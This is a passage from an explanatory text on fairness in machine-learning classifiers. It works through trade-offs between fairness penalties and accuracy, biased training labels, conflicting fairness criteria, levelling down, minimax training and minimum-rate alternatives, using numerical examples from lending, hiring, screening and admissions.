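The researchers measured performance by precision, the share of people selected who had the need or problem. They defined fairness as selecting the same share of the people with that need or problem in every group. Without an adjustment, the share selected in the Kansas programme was 40–100% higher for white people than for Black people. Setting a separate threshold for each group made the shares nearly equal. The researchers tested the adjusted models on later data than they had used to set the thresholds, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings.

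Rodolfa and his co-authors suggest that the limit on places explains much of this. With a fixed number of places, closing the gap means swapping people just above the cutoff for people just below it. If the programme in Kansas made 50 swaps and each pair differed by 0.10 in the probability of need, precision would fall by only one percentage point. They expect accuracy to fall more where places are less scarce or where a model predicts much better for one group. Their result may therefore not apply to a lender that can approve every good applicant.

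Fairness and accuracy can improve together. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 million US property sales. Local governments tax homes on their estimated value, and poor estimates tend towards the average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax and owners of expensive homes pay too little. Adding information to simulated valuation models improved accuracy in most cases, and in more than 99% of those cases fairness improved too. The existing valuations were so far from the best possible that neither had to be sacrificed for the other. A fairness penalty can still reduce accuracy, but these results are a reason to look for better data before adding one.

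A plain penalty loses some accuracy by correcting gaps that are only noise. A penalty that accounts for uncertainty can avoid part of that loss.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All these studies measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. If the records are unfair, a model that looks less accurate may make better decisions.

Suppose an employer trains a classifier on managers' ratings of past staff. There are 100 people in each group, and 50 in each do good work. The managers rate everyone in group A correctly but give poor ratings to 20 of the 50 good workers in group B. The records therefore show rates of 50% and 30%. A classifier that reproduces the ratings would hire 50 people from A and 30 from B, with no apparent mistakes and a disparity of 0.20. A statistical parity penalty could remove that disparity in several ways:

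| Change in hiring | Errors according to the ratings | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| Hire the 20 underrated workers from B | 20 | 0 |
| Hire 20 people at random from B's poor ratings | 20 | about 29 |
| Hire 20 fewer people from A | 20 | 40 |

All three ways of reaching parity look equally inaccurate when measured against the ratings, but one removes every true error and the other two reduce true accuracy. Extra hires raise true accuracy only if more than half of them do good work. This requires the underrated workers to resemble people with good ratings, so that the classifier ranks them above the rest of group B. The penalty must also work mainly by raising hiring in group B rather than lowering it in group A.

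An equal opportunity penalty would not help, because it is calculated only from people with good ratings, and the original classifier already hires all of them in both groups.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers train models on 80% of the original records with increasing fairness penalty weights. They correct the other 20% to approximate a fairer world, then measure the models' performance on those corrected records. If performance improves as the weight rises, bias in the original records caused at least part of the trade-off measured on them.

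The conclusion depends on the correction being accurate. A correction that gave both groups the same base rate would favour statistical parity almost by construction. In the employer's case, records showing 50% and 30% could come from biased managers or from a real difference, perhaps because one group received less training. The ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the employer needs other evidence, such as output figures or a second rating from someone who doesn't know the worker's group.

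### Why one penalty cannot satisfy every criterion

Unequal base rates also create conflicts between fairness criteria. Suppose a classifier approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. It therefore satisfies equalised odds. The share of approved applicants who repay is

0.8q / [0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)]

where q is the group's base rate. This is 80% in group A, where q is 0.5, but only 63% in group B, where q is 0.3, so predictive parity fails. To raise group B's figure to 80% while still approving 80% of its good borrowers, the lender could approve only 8.6% of the bad ones, compared with 20% in group A. Predictive parity would then hold and equalised odds would fail.

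As Zhao and Gordon explain, Chouldechova proved in 2017 that no imperfect yes/no classifier can satisfy both criteria when base rates differ. Kleinberg and co-authors found the same conflict between equalised odds and calibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay.

The calibration result affects training because log loss rewards calibrated scores. When base rates differ, log loss and an equalised odds penalty conflict for an imperfect model, whatever the value of λ. Adding a predictive parity penalty would give training another target that it cannot reach at the same time.

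Equal opportunity is less demanding, and the lender's revised classifier satisfies both it and predictive parity. The remaining inequality is that, among people who would not repay, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get a loan.

A developer therefore has to decide which inequality matters least. Rodolfa and his co-authors recommend starting with how a decision affects people. If a programme offers help, the worst mistake is to miss someone in need, so they compare the share of people in need it reaches in each group. If the decision is a punishment, such as denying bail, the rate of mistaken punishment is more important to compare.

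### Closing a gap by making people worse off

A disparity measures only the difference between groups, so a penalty on it can fall when the better-off group does worse. Suppose a screening programme finds cancer in 90 of the 100 group A patients who have it, and in 70 of the 100 in group B. Missing 20 more cases in group A would remove the disparity without helping anyone in group B.

| Result | Found in A | Found in B | Disparity | Total missed |
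|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 70 | 0.20 | 40 |
| Better detection in B | 90 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| Worse detection in A | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Worse detection in both | 60 | 60 | 0 | 80 |

The last three results all have an equal opportunity penalty of zero. The one with better detection in B has the lowest prediction loss, but training can reach it only if the data make such detection possible. If they don't, a heavy penalty can close the gap only by worsening detection in A.

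Philosophers call it levelling down when the better-off group loses and the worse-off group gains nothing. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that this is common in fair machine learning and rarely justified. In medicine, it harms patients only to improve a fairness metric. They also argue that levelling down shows too little concern for the people affected and wastes a chance to help disadvantaged groups. They cite research by Zietlow and co-authors that found the problem in deep networks for computer vision.

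Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, examined whether penalised models lose accuracy unnecessarily. They trained logistic regressions on three samples of US employment data, with a penalty on unfairness between individuals, and measured prediction loss separately for men and women. As the penalty weight increased, the models moved well away from the Pareto front for these two losses, which means that an alternative model predicted better for one sex and no worse for the other.

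Meta changed how it delivers adverts for opportunities after a legal settlement required more equal delivery. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system reduced the differences measured under the settlement, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the adverts. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated ad delivery and found that a fairness constraint made men worse off without making women better off when competition from other advertisers was strong. Requiring the platform to show the same total number of adverts prevented this and moved the cost to the platform.

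Several replies weaken the objection. When places are scarce, as in Rodolfa and colleagues' programmes, one group can receive more only if the other receives fewer, so the loss is a transfer. Mittelstadt and his co-authors exclude such cases. A lower approval rate may also remove an advantage that the group should never have had, for instance if managers overrated its members. Some philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, hold that inequality can be bad even when nobody is worse off because of it. Someone with that view could prefer a model off the Pareto front if it were fairer than every model on it. This position is harder to defend for cancer screening than for the distribution of jobs or status.

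Equalising two groups can raise the disadvantaged group instead of lowering the advantaged one. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to follow a rule based on its costs and rewards. Giving both groups equal incentives raises the disadvantaged group in one example and lowers the advantaged group in another. The examples differ only in how costly compliance is for the second group.

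### Minimax training and minimum rates

Minimax fairness replaces the gap with the position of the worst-off group. Training minimises the largest group loss:

minimise max(loss in A, loss in B)

Here are three models that a lender might choose from:

| Model | Loss in A | Loss in B | Gap | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Equal losses | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
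| Minimax | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

A heavy enough penalty on the gap selects the model with equal losses, which is worst for both groups. Minimax training selects the third model, where group A still loses a little but group B gains.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) proves a similar contrast for acceptance rates. In its model, putting more weight on equality between groups can lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate, but putting more weight on a Rawlsian measure, which focuses on the worst-off group, never lowers either group's rate.

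In minimax training, a group whose outcomes are inherently hard to predict can dominate even when the model's predictions for that group can barely improve. As Tanji and colleagues point out, no one can predict how minimax training will affect a particular fairness measure. Their method, BADR, searches the models on the Pareto front for the one that scores best on a measure the user chooses. Staying on the front rules out needless losses, but a large disparity can remain if every model there has one.

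Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to set a minimum rate for every group. The screening programme could require detection of at least 85% in each group, which would leave group A's rate at 90% and direct all the effort at group B. Somebody has to choose the minimum, and it may be unattainable.

Sampling error affects these alternatives too. The group with the largest measured loss is often a small one whose loss looks high by chance, so minimax training can fit noise. A minimum rate involves one group at a time, so its uncertainty is easier to state. If the programme found 27 of 30 cancers in group B, the observed rate would be 90%, but the 95% interval would run from roughly 74% to 97%, so the programme could not yet claim to meet a minimum of 85%.

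### Equal rates with unequal consequences

Even exact parity in decisions can leave one group much worse off, because the same decision can have different consequences. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, give the example of a college that admits 80% of applicants from each of two groups. Of those admitted, 90% of the standard group complete their degree but only 70% of the protected group do. If a degree is worth 170,000 and every other outcome is worth nothing, the average difference per applicant is

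170,000 × 0.80 × (0.90 − 0.70) = 27,200

With equal admission rates, a statistical parity penalty would be zero. Admitting every applicant from the protected group would still leave a difference of 3,400, so the college would also have to improve completion rates. If people who drop out also owe 60,000 in student debt, the difference at equal admission rates rises to 36,800.

Fadina and Schmidt also prove a limit on the inequality that can remain when groups have nearly equal rates. Suppose the groups differ by at most ε in three probabilities: being approved, being approved and succeeding, and being rejected when one would have failed. If the relevant differences in value between outcomes are at most K, the protected group's average disadvantage is at most 3εK. With ε = 0.01 and K = 230,000, the limit is 6,900. A gap of one percentage point may therefore be serious when the decision concerns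 a degree or a home, even if it is trivial for a small loan.

The same approach shows when an extra approval helps the person who receives it. In Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage example, a borrower who repays ends up with 310,000, one who defaults with 160,000, and a rejected applicant with 190,000. A mortgage therefore benefits applicants on average if their probability of repaying is above 20%. Lowering group B's threshold from 0.50 to 0.31, as in the earlier calculation, would benefit the extra borrowers on average even though most of them would default, and the lender would bear any losses on their loans. If default left a borrower with only 50,000, the break-even probability would rise to 54%, and the same change would leave the extra borrowers worse off on average.
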